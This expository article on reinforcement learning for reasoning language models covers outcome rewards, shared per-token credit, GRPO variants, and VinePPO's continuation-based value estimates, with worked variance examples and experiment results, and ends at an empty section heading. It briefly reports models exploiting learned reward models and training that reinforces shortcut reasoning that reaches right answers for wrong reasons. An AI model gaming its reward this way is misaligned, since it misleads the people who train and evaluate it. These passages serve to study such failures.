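# Variance of outcome-based credit assignment over long reasoning chains

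## How one final score trains a long chain of reasoning

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which actions in a long series deserve credit or blame for a result that arrives only at the end. It is a central problem in teaching language models to reason by reinforcement learning. The model writes a solution, a program checks the final answer and returns a single number, and the training algorithm makes the model more likely to write what led to correct answers and less likely to write what led to wrong ones. The solution may run to tens of thousands of tokens (the words and fragments of words that a model reads and writes), and the simplest methods use that one number to assign credit to every token. This credits each token correctly on average, but training uses a limited number of sampled solutions, so the credit any particular token receives is very noisy. Researchers disagree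 about how much this noise matters and how much effort it is worth spending to reduce it.

### From a sampled response to an update

A language model takes a text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software samples one token from those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats until the model produces an end marker or reaches the token limit. A *response* is one complete chain of reasoning with its final answer. A *prefix* is the prompt plus the part of the response written so far.

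The *outcome reward* comes once, at the end of the response. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), a critical study of the training recipe behind DeepSeek-R1-Zero, uses a reward of 1 if the response contains the correct final answer and 0 if it doesn't. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), by the model's developer, DeepSeek-AI, describes a rule that compares the final answer with the known solution or runs the model's code against test cases. The paper also describes an equally weighted reward for putting the reasoning between the right tags, but neither scheme grades the reasoning itself.

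A single final score provides little information about a long response. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, puts a typical response at about 500 tokens for grade-school word problems and at 10,000 to more than 30,000 for hard competition mathematics.

The update then works token by token. For each token, the training algorithm computes the direction in which to move the model's parameters so that this token becomes more probable after this prefix. It multiplies that direction by a number, the token's credit. Positive credit raises the token's log-probability, negative credit lowers it, and a credit twice as large pushes twice as hard. In its simplest form the update from one response is

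$$\hat g=(R-b)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)$$

Here $R$ is the outcome reward, $b$ is a reference score discussed below, $T$ is the number of tokens, $\theta$ is the model's parameters, and $\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)$ is the probability that the model gives to token $y_t$ after the prefix $s_t$. Because $R-b$ is outside the sum, all tokens receive *shared credit*, meaning that every token gets the same factor, whether it belongs to a decisive insight or is the comma after it.

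The formula is much older than language models. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, named this family of algorithms REINFORCE and worked out a version for episodes with many time steps and a single reward at the end. He proved that its average update points in a direction that increases expected reward. He also reported that it was especially slow, which he found unsurprising because it works by "spreading credit or blame uniformly over all past times".

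### Value, advantage and baseline

To measure the error in a token's credit, we need to know what the credit should be. The *value* of a prefix, $V(s)$, is the probability that the current model reaches a correct answer when it continues from that prefix. Value changes during training because it depends on how the model tends to continue.

The *advantage* of a token is how much it raises or lowers the value. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, write it as a difference between neighbouring values, which for a reward that comes only at the end is

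$$A_t=V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$$

with the reward itself standing in for the next value at the last token. The same definition works for a whole reasoning step in place of a token. If the model had a 40% chance before a step and a 60% chance after it, the step has an advantage of +0.2.

The advantages of all the tokens in a response sum to $R-V(x)$, the final reward minus the value of the prompt $x$, because the values in the middle cancel. This sum is exactly the shared credit when $b$ equals the prompt's value. Each token then receives the total for the whole response, which includes the contributions of all the other tokens as well as its own.

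The reference score $b$ is the *baseline*. Subtracting it doesn't change the average update, provided it does not depend on which token the model picked. The reason is short. The probabilities of all the possible next tokens sum to one whatever the parameters are, so

$$\sum_{y}\pi_\theta(y\mid s)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid s)=\nabla_\theta\sum_{y}\pi_\theta(y\mid s)=\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

and any constant multiplied by zero is still zero. Pushing every option up by the same amount gets nowhere. What a baseline does change is the scatter of the updates, and it can reduce that a good deal. Rewards of 0 and 1 need the help: as Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an online textbook, points out, they sit at two extremes instead of clustering together, which makes estimates from a small set of responses jumpy.

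Two words for error will recur. *Bias* is the error that would remain after averaging over endless samples. *Variance* is the scatter that averaging removes. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, split the expected squared error of an update into the two parts:

$$\text{expected squared error}=\lVert\text{bias}\rVert^2+\frac{\text{variance}}{B}$$

The *batch size* $B$ is the number of responses in one update, across all prompts, and "variance" here means the variance per response. A larger batch shrinks the second term but does not change the first.

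### The group as its own baseline

The natural baseline is the prompt's value, but nobody knows it. One way to estimate it is to let the model answer the same prompt several times and take the average reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) built an algorithm on this idea, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO. The standard method at the time trained a second network, usually about as large as the model itself, to predict values, and GRPO did away with it. It samples a group of $G$ responses to one prompt, with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, and gives every token of response $i$ the credit

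$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The mean is the baseline. The division by the standard deviation is a separate decision, and a contested one. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* proposes to drop it, which leaves

$$\tilde A_i=r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)$$

and calls the result Dr. GRPO, for "done right". (Dr. GRPO also drops a division by response length from the original objective.) Numbers make the difference plain. Take sixteen responses to a hard prompt, one of them correct. Without the division, the correct response gets about +0.94 and each wrong one about −0.06. The standard deviation of that group is 0.24, so dividing by it turns these into +3.87 and −0.26. For a prompt that the model solves half the time, the standard deviation is 0.5 and the credits go from ±0.5 to ±1. The division therefore multiplies the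 lopsided group by about four and the balanced one by two.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* treats this division as a bias, since it gives very easy and very hard prompts more weight than simply maximizing expected reward would. Lambert sees a drawback to removing it, because the model may learn most from hard prompts, such as those on which one response in sixteen succeeds, and these count for less without the division. With or without the division, a group in which all the responses succeed or all fail provides no learning signal, because every reward equals the mean.

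The group mean includes the reward of the response being scored, so it isn't quite independent of the tokens in that response. Leave-one-out REINFORCE avoids this by averaging only over the other responses. The change is trivial because the resulting credit is the Dr. GRPO credit multiplied by $G/(G-1)$, a constant that the learning rate can absorb.

*DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64 and batches of 1,024, with responses of at most 1,024 tokens. A year later, *DeepSeek-R1* used groups of 16 and batches of 512, and limited R1-Zero's responses to 32,768 tokens at first and 65,536 later. The maximum response length was therefore 32 and then 64 times that of *DeepSeekMath*, with half as many scores per update.

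### A worked example

Suppose that the first step of a response can be good or bad, and that the model picks each half the time. It reaches a correct answer in 60% of cases after a good step and 20% after a bad one. The value of the prompt is then the average, 0.4. The good step has an advantage of +0.2 and the bad step −0.2, and an ideal training signal for each step would equal its advantage.

Under shared credit with a baseline of 0.4, a correct response gets 1 − 0.4 = +0.6 and a wrong one gets 0 − 0.4 = −0.4, whatever the first step was.

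| First step | Final answer | Share of responses | True advantage of the step | Shared credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Correct | 30% | +0.2 | +0.6 |
| Good | Wrong | 20% | +0.2 | −0.4 |
| Bad | Correct | 10% | −0.2 | +0.6 |
| Bad | Wrong | 40% | −0.2 | −0.4 |

The credit is wrong in every row. In 30% of responses it even has the wrong sign, so training discourages a good first step or encourages a bad one. But the average credit is correct for both steps. It is 0.6 × 0.6 − 0.4 × 0.4 = +0.2 for the good step and, calculated the same way, −0.2 for the bad one.

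The credit varies widely around that average. For a good step, its standard deviation is √(0.6 × 0.4), or 0.49, about two and a half times the advantage it is used to estimate. All of that spread comes from the later tokens. The good step always contributes +0.2, while the tokens after it contribute +0.4 if the model succeeds and −0.6 if it fails. Shared credit adds those later contributions to the first step's credit.

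The example shows how much the baseline helps. Let a single parameter, the log-odds of picking the good first step, control the choice of first step. At even odds, raising the parameter by a small amount raises the log-probability of the good step by half that amount and lowers that of the bad step by half. With no baseline, the update from one response has a mean of 0.10 and a variance of 0.09. With a baseline of 0.4, the mean is still 0.10 and the variance falls to 0.05. If the true advantages replaced the shared credit, the update would always be 0.10, with zero variance. An algorithm that could learn the true advantages efficiently could therefore still improve substantially on the baseline.

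How many samples does it take to see through the noise? Averaging the credit over $n$ visits to the good step, meaning $n$ responses that begin with it, shrinks the standard deviation of the average to $0.49/\sqrt n$. A common yardstick is that an effect should stand two standard errors from zero before anyone takes it for more than luck. That requires

$$n=\left(\frac{2\times0.49}{0.2}\right)^2\approx 24$$

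Twenty-four visits to the good step require about 48 responses, because only half of responses start with it. A group of sixteen responses would contain the step about eight times, and after exactly eight visits its average credit is still negative about 17% of the time.

A step that matters less might move the value only from 0.40 to 0.42, an advantage of 0.02. The spread hardly changes, because the final answer is still nearly as uncertain, but the advantage is ten times smaller. The number of visits needed grows with the square of that ratio, to about 2,400.

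Most steps probably have little effect on whether the final answer is correct. Kazemnejad and colleagues estimated the advantages of individual steps on part of MATH, a collection of competition problems, and found that most steps had little or no advantage. In one response they analyzed, a single step was critical, and the model always finished correctly after it. A long response likely has a few steps that matter a lot and many that hardly matter, all of which receive the same credit.

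Reaching 2,400 visits takes 4,800 responses to one prompt, or 300 appearances of that prompt at sixteen responses each. R1-Zero's whole training run went through its questions only 1.6 times, yet the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Part of the explanation must be that the evidence for a step doesn't have to come from one prompt. The same parameters produce similar steps on thousands of others, so visits to a habit such as checking an intermediate result come from all over the training set, and many small noisy updates can add up to a reliable one. The visit counts are best read as a measure of how weak the evidence from each response is, rather than as a minimum below which nothing can be learned.

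The credit each step receives from the final score is right on average but mostly luck in any single case. One way to reduce this noise is to average over more responses, with larger groups or larger batches, which keeps the method simple and avoids adding a second model whose errors could distort training. Kazemnejad and colleagues instead estimate the value of each prefix by restarting the model from it, sampling several fresh *continuations*, and taking the share that succeed. They then credit each step with the change from one estimate to the next. An older approach is to train a *critic*, a network that predicts the value of any prefix. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the method that GRPO simplified, does this. A critic can cut the variance without sampling any continuations, but wherever its predictions replace the actual final reward, its errors introduce a bias that averaging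 can't remove.

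## The case for giving every token the same credit

In the worked example, shared credit was correct on average for a single step. The first argument for shared credit is a proof that this holds in general. Its supporters add, on practical grounds, that leaving out the critic saves memory and removes a source of error, and that this kind of training has already produced strong reasoning models.

### Why the average is right

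Take a response that has reached the prefix $s_t$, and suppose the model picks the token $y_t$ next. The expected reward is now the value of the new prefix, $V(s_{t+1})$. Subtracting the baseline and splitting the result in two gives

$$\mathbb E[R-b\mid s_t,y_t]=\underbrace{V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)}_{\text{the token's advantage}}+\underbrace{V(s_t)-b}_{\text{the same for every }y_t}$$

If the baseline equals the value of the current prefix, the second part is zero and the expected credit is exactly the token's advantage. Shared credit uses one baseline for the whole response, usually an estimate of the prompt's value, so after the first token the second part is rarely zero. It still drops out of the average update, as a baseline does, because it doesn't depend on which token the model picks. What remains is

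$$\mathbb E\Big[(R-b)\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)\Big]=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t}A_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)\Big]$$

The average update under shared credit (left side) equals the average update computed from every token's true advantage (right side), however long the response is.

The cancellation holds even when a mistake receives positive credit on average. Suppose a good first step has brought the value to 0.6, and the second step is equally likely to raise it to 0.7 or lower it to 0.5. With a baseline of 0.4, the average credit is +0.3 for the better second step and +0.1 for the worse one. Because the probabilities of the two options sum to one, only the difference between their credits affects the average update. That difference is 0.2, the same as between the true advantages of +0.1 and −0.1. If a single log-odds parameter controls the choice, the average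 update is 0.05 whether training uses the shared credit or the true advantages.

Pang and Wang (2026), in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, extend the argument to GRPO. They find that for large groups, the average GRPO update is approximately the true gradient divided by $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the model's success rate on the prompt. This division does not change the relative credit of the tokens within a response.

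The total score of a response is enough for an unbiased estimate of the update, even if every token earns a reward of its own. *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (He, Xia and colleagues, 2025) proves this in its Trajectory Policy Gradient Theorem. The theorem assumes that each token has a true reward that nobody can observe, and that these rewards add up to the score of the whole response. So far the reward has arrived only at the end, but He, Xia and colleagues argue that it makes little sense to credit the last token with everything, because a reader can usually grasp the idea of a response from its first 80%.

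The proof uses the same cancellation. Proper credit for a token depends on the rewards from that token onward. The total score also includes earlier rewards, but the prefix determines these, so they are the same for every possible next token and cancel on average.

The theorem requires the score to be the sum of what the tokens deserve. If a response contains three bad steps but reaches the right answer by luck, an answer checker gives it 1, and averaging cannot recover the penalties for those steps because the score never included them. He et al. therefore advise developers to include whatever they can measure, including detectable errors in the steps, in the single score for the response.

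Despite its title, the paper that proposes TRePO defends rewards for whole responses, not equal credit for every token. It doesn't claim that equal credit is efficient. Good and bad prefixes call for very different baselines, it argues, so a separate baseline for each prefix would probably give smoother updates than GRPO's single one. TRePO samples extra continuations from selected points in the response.

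### Training without a critic

A critic comes with no guarantee like the one above. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), the *Nature* version of the R1 paper, explains why long reasoning is especially hard for a critic. The critic learns only from final rewards, and a model that reasons at length tends to go back and revise what it wrote, so the early part of a response poorly predicts how it will end.

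One experiment compared PPO with GRPO on the MATH problems, using a model with 16 billion parameters, of which 2.4 billion are active per token. PPO's λ setting controls *bootstrapping*, the use of the critic's later predictions in place of the actual final reward. At 0.95, the default in most open-source versions, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO. At 1.0, where PPO uses the actual reward and keeps the critic only as a baseline, it nearly caught up. This suggests that bootstrapping was the main problem, more than the critic itself. This is a single comparison on one model, but it shows why a team might decide that a critic isn't worth the effort of tuning.

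The critic also uses memory. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts a model of 70 billion parameters at 140 gigabytes, and a separate critic of the same size doubles that. The training software must also store extra numbers to update each of the critic's parameters. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on this kind of training, estimates that dropping the critic frees close to half of a run's memory. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* adds that the critic needs many samples to predict well, and that its poor predictions early in training can destabilize the model learning from them.

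*DeepSeek-R1* reports that DeepSeek's researchers used no neural reward model for reasoning tasks, either for final answers or for individual steps, because they had seen models exploit such reward models during large-scale training. The model being trained may find text that the reward model scores highly but that doesn't solve the problem. A rule that compares the final answer with a known solution is harder to fool in this way.

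R1-Zero's training record also supports giving every token the same credit. Training took 10,400 updates of 512 responses each, or about 5.3 million scored responses. Over the run, the model's responses grew longer, it began to stop and reconsider its own steps, and its use of the word "wait" rose suddenly. The reward covered only the answer and the format, so it did not directly reward reconsideration. When the researchers sampled many answers to each AIME problem and took the most common one, the model's accuracy reached 86.7%.

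That was in January 2025, and critic-free training has since become common. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes GRPO as widely used for reasoning models. *GAGPO* (2026) lists several related methods that also have no critic, including DAPO and GSPO. GAGPO is itself one of several newer methods that keep the groups and leave out the critic but try to give different steps different credit. Wei and colleagues also find that critics are worth using when the compute budget is small, while GRPO matches PPO with less compute when the budget is large.

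Giving every token the same credit can work at great scale, but we can't tell from the record how many of those 5.3 million responses a less noisy method would have needed.

### Do correct chains come out ahead?

The identity concerns success, and a response can succeed with bad reasoning. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, offer a theorem to connect the two. They call a chain correct if its reasoning is logically accurate and complete. A response with a correct chain reaches the right answer with probability $\alpha$, and a response with an incorrect chain does so with probability $\beta$. The theorem has two assumptions:

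- $\alpha$ is greater than $\beta$, so correct reasoning helps.
- The group is large enough for its mean and standard deviation to settle at their true values, and its rewards are not all the same.

The proof takes a few lines. If a share $p_c$ of the responses have correct chains, the mean reward is

$$\mu=p_c\,\alpha+(1-p_c)\,\beta$$

GRPO subtracts this mean and divides by the standard deviation $\sigma$, so the expected credit of a correct chain is $(\alpha-\mu)/\sigma$ and that of an incorrect chain is $(\beta-\mu)/\sigma$. Putting in the formula for $\mu$ gives

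$$\mathbb E[\hat A\mid\text{correct}]=\frac{(1-p_c)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma},\qquad \mathbb E[\hat A\mid\text{incorrect}]=-\frac{p_c(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

Since $\alpha$ exceeds $\beta$, the first is positive and the second is negative.

The running example fits if "good first step" stands for "correct chain". Then $\alpha$ is 0.6, $\beta$ is 0.2 and half the chains are correct. The mean is 0.4, the standard deviation is 0.49, and the expected credits are +0.41 and −0.41. As training makes correct chains more common, the expected credit for a correct chain shrinks and the expected penalty for an incorrect one grows. If only 5% of chains were correct, a correct one would get +0.92 on average and an incorrect one −0.05. At 95%, the figures would be +0.04 and −0.77.

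Wen and colleagues were responding to a 2025 finding by Yue and colleagues that a base model, given enough attempts at each problem, catches up with the same model after outcome-reward training and then overtakes it. This suggested that the training only made the model quicker to find answers it could already reach. Wen and colleagues suspected that many of the base model's late successes were flukes, so they counted an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct. They used an 8-billion-parameter model to judge each chain's reasoning several times, and checked some of its judgments on the hardest problems by hand.

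On the 2024 and 2025 AIME, the trained 32-billion-parameter model now stayed ahead of its base model all the way to 1,024 attempts. The difference was less apparent on two easier problem sets, and training brought no improvement on a set with many physics questions. The researchers acknowledge that the judge could make mistakes, but the AIME result held even when they required all of its verdicts on a chain to be favorable.

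They also repeated the training themselves and tracked its progress. Among responses with correct answers, the share with correct reasoning rose from the earliest steps, consistent with the theorem, but it rose slowly. After 180 training steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial fraction of those correct answers still came with flawed reasoning. The theorem's formula suggests why this would persist. If flawed chains on an easy question also succeed nearly every time, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are almost equal, and the expected credit hardly distinguishes good reasoning from bad.

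Pang and Wang found that outcome rewards taught a model a sound method of reasoning without any labels for steps, but the model didn't reliably use it on new problems. They gave a 7-billion-parameter model the code of a function and an output, and asked for inputs that would produce that output. The model could work backward through the function or try one input after another. Rewarded only for correct inputs, it learned to work backward in 85% of its responses to problems like those in training. On three harder sets of problems, it did so less than half the time, and on the hardest its accuracy fell to 6%. Mixing in problems with only one solution nearly doubled how often the model worked backward on the harder sets.

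### What the theorem leaves open

The proof works for any feature used to divide responses, not just correctness. Whichever group succeeds more often gets positive expected credit. Wen and colleagues replace "correct" and "incorrect" with "long" and "short" to explain why responses grow during training. The same substitution works for a shortcut that produces right answers for wrong reasons. The researchers accept that the assumption about $\alpha$ and $\beta$ may fail in such cases, and that training could then reinforce incorrect chains.

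The assumption can also hold at the start and fail later. In the running example, half the chains are correct and succeed 60% of the time. If a tenth of the incorrect chains use a shortcut that always works and the rest succeed about 11% of the time, $\beta$ is still 0.2 and the theorem applies. Correct chains then get an average credit of +0.41, while chains that use the shortcut get +1.22. As the shortcut spreads, the mean reward rises. If the mean passes 0.6 while correct chains still succeed 60% of the time, the expected credit for correct chains turns negative.

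The theorem is also about whole chains, so a chain with forty sound steps and one mistake counts as incorrect, and its average credit doesn't identify the faulty step. Real groups are finite, often sixteen responses or fewer, so the mean and standard deviation are noisy.

A further gap lies in the last line of the proof, where Wen and colleagues conclude that the share of correct chains "increases monotonically". The signs of the expected credits don't establish that. An update changes the model's parameters, and because all responses depend on the same parameters, making one response more likely also changes the probabilities of others. For a single prompt, a small enough step along the average update raises the expected reward, and the expected reward can rise in more than one way:

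$$\nabla_\theta\mu=(\alpha-\beta)\nabla_\theta p_c+p_c\nabla_\theta\alpha+(1-p_c)\nabla_\theta\beta$$

Only the first term involves the share of correct chains. Suppose training lowers this share from 50% to 45% but raises the success rate of incorrect chains from 0.2 to 0.35. The mean reward rises from 0.40 to 0.46, even though $\alpha$ stays above $\beta$ throughout. The theorem gives good reason to expect correct reasoning to spread when it is the most reliable way to reach the answer, but it does not prove that this will happen.

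Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, prove more, but about a much simpler model. Their model solves a problem by choosing one elementary operation, which they call a task, at each step. A checker looks only at the final output, and training uses only the responses that pass. Whether an operation becomes more likely at a given step depends on what they call the task-advantage ratio:

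$$\rho=\frac{P(\text{success}\mid\text{the model chooses the operation})}{P(\text{success}\mid\text{the model chooses another})}$$

If the ratio is above 1, the average update makes the operation more likely, and if it is below 1, less likely. For the good first step in the running example, the ratio is 0.6/0.2, or 3. The step appears in 50% of all responses but in 75% of the successful ones, and training moves its frequency toward 75%.

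Training finds the right sequence if, at every step, the right operation's ratio exceeds 1 by some fixed margin and continues to do so as the model improves. The number of updates needed grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, which is encouraging for long chains. A fixed margin is plausible where partly correct work still helps. For example, if each wrong choice halves the chance of success, the ratio for the right choice is at least 2 however long the chain is.

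Some problems have no such margin. In one that Barzilai and colleagues analyze, the model must multiply a hidden subset of $d$ bits, each +1 or −1. Any wrong subset gives the right answer half the time by chance, so a right choice at one bit raises the success rate only if all the other choices are right too. For a model that starts by choosing at random, the margin is $1/2^{d-1}$, or about one in half a million for 20 bits. The researchers think such extreme cases are unlikely in ordinary reasoning, where mistakes usually lower the chance of success.

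In their example of outright failure, the prompt is 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the model then writes two digits. Writing 1 twice always passes, writing 2 twice passes only when the prompt is 1, and mixed answers never pass. If the model writes 1 with probability $p$ at each step, it succeeds with probability $p$ after a first 1 and $(1-p)/2$ after a first 2. The first probability is larger only if $p$ is above one third. A model that starts above that point learns to succeed every time, while one that starts below it learns to write 2s and ends up succeeding half the time.

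This result assumes infinitely many samples for each update, so noise doesn't cause the failure. Better credit assignment wouldn't prevent it either, because when $p$ is below one third, writing 1 has a negative advantage given the model's current behavior, and an update based on the true advantages would also make writing 1 less likely. The example shows a limit of learning from outcomes that applies to shared credit and to other ways of assigning credit.

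Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, looked for a related problem in real models by measuring the causal importance and sufficiency of their reasoning. To measure causal importance, they cut the reasoning off at successive points, made the model answer immediately, and recorded how far its probability for the final answer differed from its probability after the full reasoning. To measure sufficiency, they deleted the answer from the reasoning and had a second model work it out, once with the question and once without. The reasoning counts as sufficient if the two answers agree.

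Researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model with outcome rewards on 40 kinds of puzzle, many of them outside mathematics. The causal importance of the model's reasoning fell on 19 of them, and its sufficiency fell on 17. Both measures rose reliably only where accuracy had improved by more than 50 percentage points. The researchers then trained the model to answer without reasoning. On puzzles where both measures had ended up low, this worked about as well, with final accuracies about 5 points apart on average. On the others, reasoning raised accuracy by about 18 points.

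These findings are compatible with unbiased credit. If the model can answer just as well without its reasoning, the reasoning tokens barely change the chance of success. Their true advantages are then close to zero, so a correct update would, on average, barely change their probabilities. The model was small and the puzzles were chosen to suit it, so the proportions may not carry over to large models on hard mathematics, where long reasoning clearly helps.

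Yu and colleagues found two remedies that worked. On eight puzzles where both measures had been close to zero, they first trained the model to imitate 64 worked explanations from a stronger model, and both measures then rose during outcome training. They also added one of the measures to the outcome reward, which made the reasoning more sufficient and more causally important while accuracy stayed about the same. This second remedy didn't change how credit was assigned, because they computed the extra reward once per response and added it to the single score, much as He and colleagues recommend.

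## The case for estimating each step's value from fresh continuations

Shared credit is right on average but noisy for any single response. Text allows a more direct measurement because the model can restart from a partial solution and finish it again. VinePPO, the method of Kazemnejad and colleagues, does this repeatedly to estimate how much each step changed the chance of success.

### How VinePPO works

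VinePPO keeps the PPO algorithm and replaces its critic with sampling:

1. The model writes a response, and the software divides it into steps by simple rules, such as splitting at line breaks.
2. At the start of each step, the software restarts the model from the prefix $K$ times, and the model writes $K$ fresh continuations, each through to a final answer.
3. The answer checker scores the continuations. Their average reward is the estimated value of the prefix.
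4. Each step's credit is the estimate after the step minus the estimate before it. Every token in the step receives this credit. For the last step, the actual reward of the response replaces the second estimate.

In symbols, with $R_k(s)$ for the reward of the $k$-th continuation from prefix $s$,

$$\hat V(s)=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}R_k(s),\qquad \hat A_t=\hat V(s_{t+1})-\hat V(s_t)$$

where $t$ now counts steps. The model trains only on the original response, and the software discards the continuations. Wang and colleagues had already used continuations in *Math-Shepherd* (2023) to label steps for a process reward model, a separate model that scores individual steps, whereas VinePPO puts the estimates straight into the update.

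The estimates are unbiased for any $K$. A continuation receives a reward of 1 with probability $V(s)$ and 0 otherwise, so its expected reward is $V(s)$. The average of $K$ such rewards has the same expectation, so the expected difference between two estimates is the true advantage. This holds only if the continuations come from the current model under the same conditions as the original response, including the token limit and the randomness of sampling. Zhang stresses that a different way of continuing defines a different quantity, which may not be the one needed for training.

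Errors at neighboring steps also offset each other. If the continuations overestimate the value of a prefix, the last step in that prefix gets too much credit and the next step gets too little, by the same amount.

### The noise in the running example

The good first step raises the value from 0.4 to 0.6. At $K=1$, its credit is the result of one continuation after the step minus the result of one from the prompt, so it can only be +1, 0 or −1. The mean is +0.2, as it should be. The variances of the two results add up, and for general $K$ the standard deviation is

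$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6\times0.4}{K}+\frac{0.4\times0.6}{K}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.48}{K}}$$

The standard deviation is 0.69 at $K=1$, worse than the 0.49 of shared credit. The two methods are equally noisy at $K=2$, and at $K=9$ the standard deviation falls to 0.23.

Under the two-standard-error criterion, using nine continuations per prefix reduces the number of visits needed from 24 to about five. But each visit uses 18 continuations, so the total required is about 96. Someone interested only in this first step would do better to collect 48 ordinary responses.

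The method does better later in a response, when the outcome is more settled. Suppose the model has nearly solved the problem, so the value is 0.95, and the next step doesn't change it. That step's true advantage is zero, but shared credit gives it +0.6 or −0.4, depending on the final answer. Even with one continuation from each prefix, the two results agree about 90% of the time, and when they do, the credit is zero. In the earlier example, where the model always finished correctly after one critical step, continuations would give no credit or blame to the steps between that one and the last.

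This is one reason why a small $K$ can work in training. Another is that the sampling errors are independent, so they tend to cancel when an update averages over hundreds of responses. A third is that the rewards are bounded. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Segment Policy Optimization* that a reward of 0 or 1 has a variance of at most 0.25. With nine continuations, the standard deviation of an estimated value is therefore at most 0.17. They found that four or nine continuations were enough for effective training.

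### The experiments

Kazemnejad and colleagues trained two models, RhoMath with 1.1 billion parameters and DeepSeekMath with 7 billion. They used MATH and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They first trained each model to imitate solutions from the training set. With every method, they then trained on 64 responses per question, eight in each of eight passes through the data. They searched widely for good PPO settings and used the same ones for VinePPO, with $K=9$. They tuned GRPO and RLOO, the leave-one-out version of REINFORCE, somewhat further.

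| Method | MATH, 1.1B | MATH, 7B | GSM8K, 1.1B | GSM8K, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 15.5% | 32.8% | 40.3% | 69.6% |
| RLOO | 17.3% | 36.8% | 44.5% | 75.3% |
| GRPO | 17.8% | 36.4% | 44.6% | 74.8% |
| PPO | 18.1% | 42.8% | 50.1% | 78.9% |
| VinePPO | 23.0% | 46.0% | 53.4% | 80.1% |

VinePPO beat GRPO by 5 to 10 points and PPO by 1 to 5. It also reached higher test accuracy than the other methods at the same training accuracy, so it generalized better from the problems it had learned to solve.

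For the small model on MATH, accuracy rose from 19.9% with one continuation per prefix to 21.2% with three and 23.0% with nine. Even one continuation was enough to beat PPO and GRPO, which is surprising given the calculation for the first step of the running example. This is probably because real responses contain many steps like the one at 0.95.

The equal count of 64 responses excludes the continuations, so VinePPO generated far more text than the other methods. Time on the same hardware is a fairer measure. On MATH, a VinePPO iteration took up to five times as long as a PPO iteration for the small model and up to twice as long for the larger one. But VinePPO matched PPO's best accuracy in a ninth of the steps for the small model and a little over a third for the larger one, so it needed only a third of the time for the small model and two-thirds for the larger one. The small model also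 learned faster overall with nine continuations than with one or three, even though each iteration took longer. GRPO and RLOO ended below PPO's accuracy in all four settings.

### What the critic had learned

PPO and VinePPO differed only in how they estimated values, so Kazemnejad and colleagues examined those estimates to explain the difference in results. They took prefixes from the 7-billion-parameter model's responses to MATH problems and sampled 256 continuations from each. They treated the average return, which had a standard error of at most 0.03, as the prefix's true value.

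PPO's critic gave very high values to many prefixes with almost no chance of success, and very low values to many promising ones. The share of its predictions within 0.05 of the true value started low and rose to about 65% during training. For VinePPO's estimates, that share stayed between 70% and 90%. The critic's predictions also became less accurate toward the end of a response, while VinePPO's estimates became more accurate. The researchers suspect that the critic had partly memorized the openings of solutions, which vary less than the later parts.

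A second test came closer to what credit assignment requires. The researchers sampled five possible next steps from one prefix and checked whether each method gave its highest estimate to the step with the highest true value. For most of training, the critic did little better than the one-in-five success rate of guessing, while VinePPO usually picked the right step. Some steps may have had nearly equal values, which would make the test hard for any method, but both methods faced the same steps.

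This critic was well trained by the usual measure, since its predictions accounted for 70% to 90% of the variation in outcomes. The two findings are compatible if most of that variation is between problems. A critic can predict most outcomes well by separating easy problems from hard ones, without identifying the better of two next steps. Only the ability to compare steps helps with credit assignment, because the problem's difficulty cancels when the algorithm subtracts one value from the next. The test covers one way of training a critic, and later researchers have made critics more accurate.

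### The cost on long chains

Suppose a response has 10,000 tokens in 100 steps of 100 tokens. A continuation from the prompt is about 10,000 tokens long, one from the end of the first step about 9,900, and so on down to 100 tokens for the last. One continuation from each of the 100 prefixes adds up to 505,000 tokens, and nine from each to about 4.5 million. In general, for a response of $T$ tokens in $m$ equal steps,

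$$\text{continuation tokens}\approx K\,T\,\frac{m+1}{2}$$

The model therefore generates about 450 tokens of continuations for every token it trains on. Kazemnejad and colleagues give a top speed of 5,000 tokens per second for a 7-billion-parameter model on one Nvidia A100 processor. At that speed, generating the continuations for a single response takes 15 minutes. For a batch of 512 responses, it would take about 129 processor-hours, compared with 17 minutes to generate the responses themselves.

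The method was practical on MATH because the solutions were short, averaging about eight steps according to Guo and colleagues. With $m=8$ and $K=9$, the formula gives about 40 continuation tokens per training token, and many short continuations can run in parallel on one processor. If step length stays the same, the number of continuation tokens grows with the square of the response's length, so a 30,000-token response would need about 41 million.

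Guo and colleagues considered VinePPO impractical for longer reasoning, so they left it out of their experiments on it. Researchers have since looked for ways to estimate values from sampled continuations while generating far fewer of them.

### Fewer places to restart

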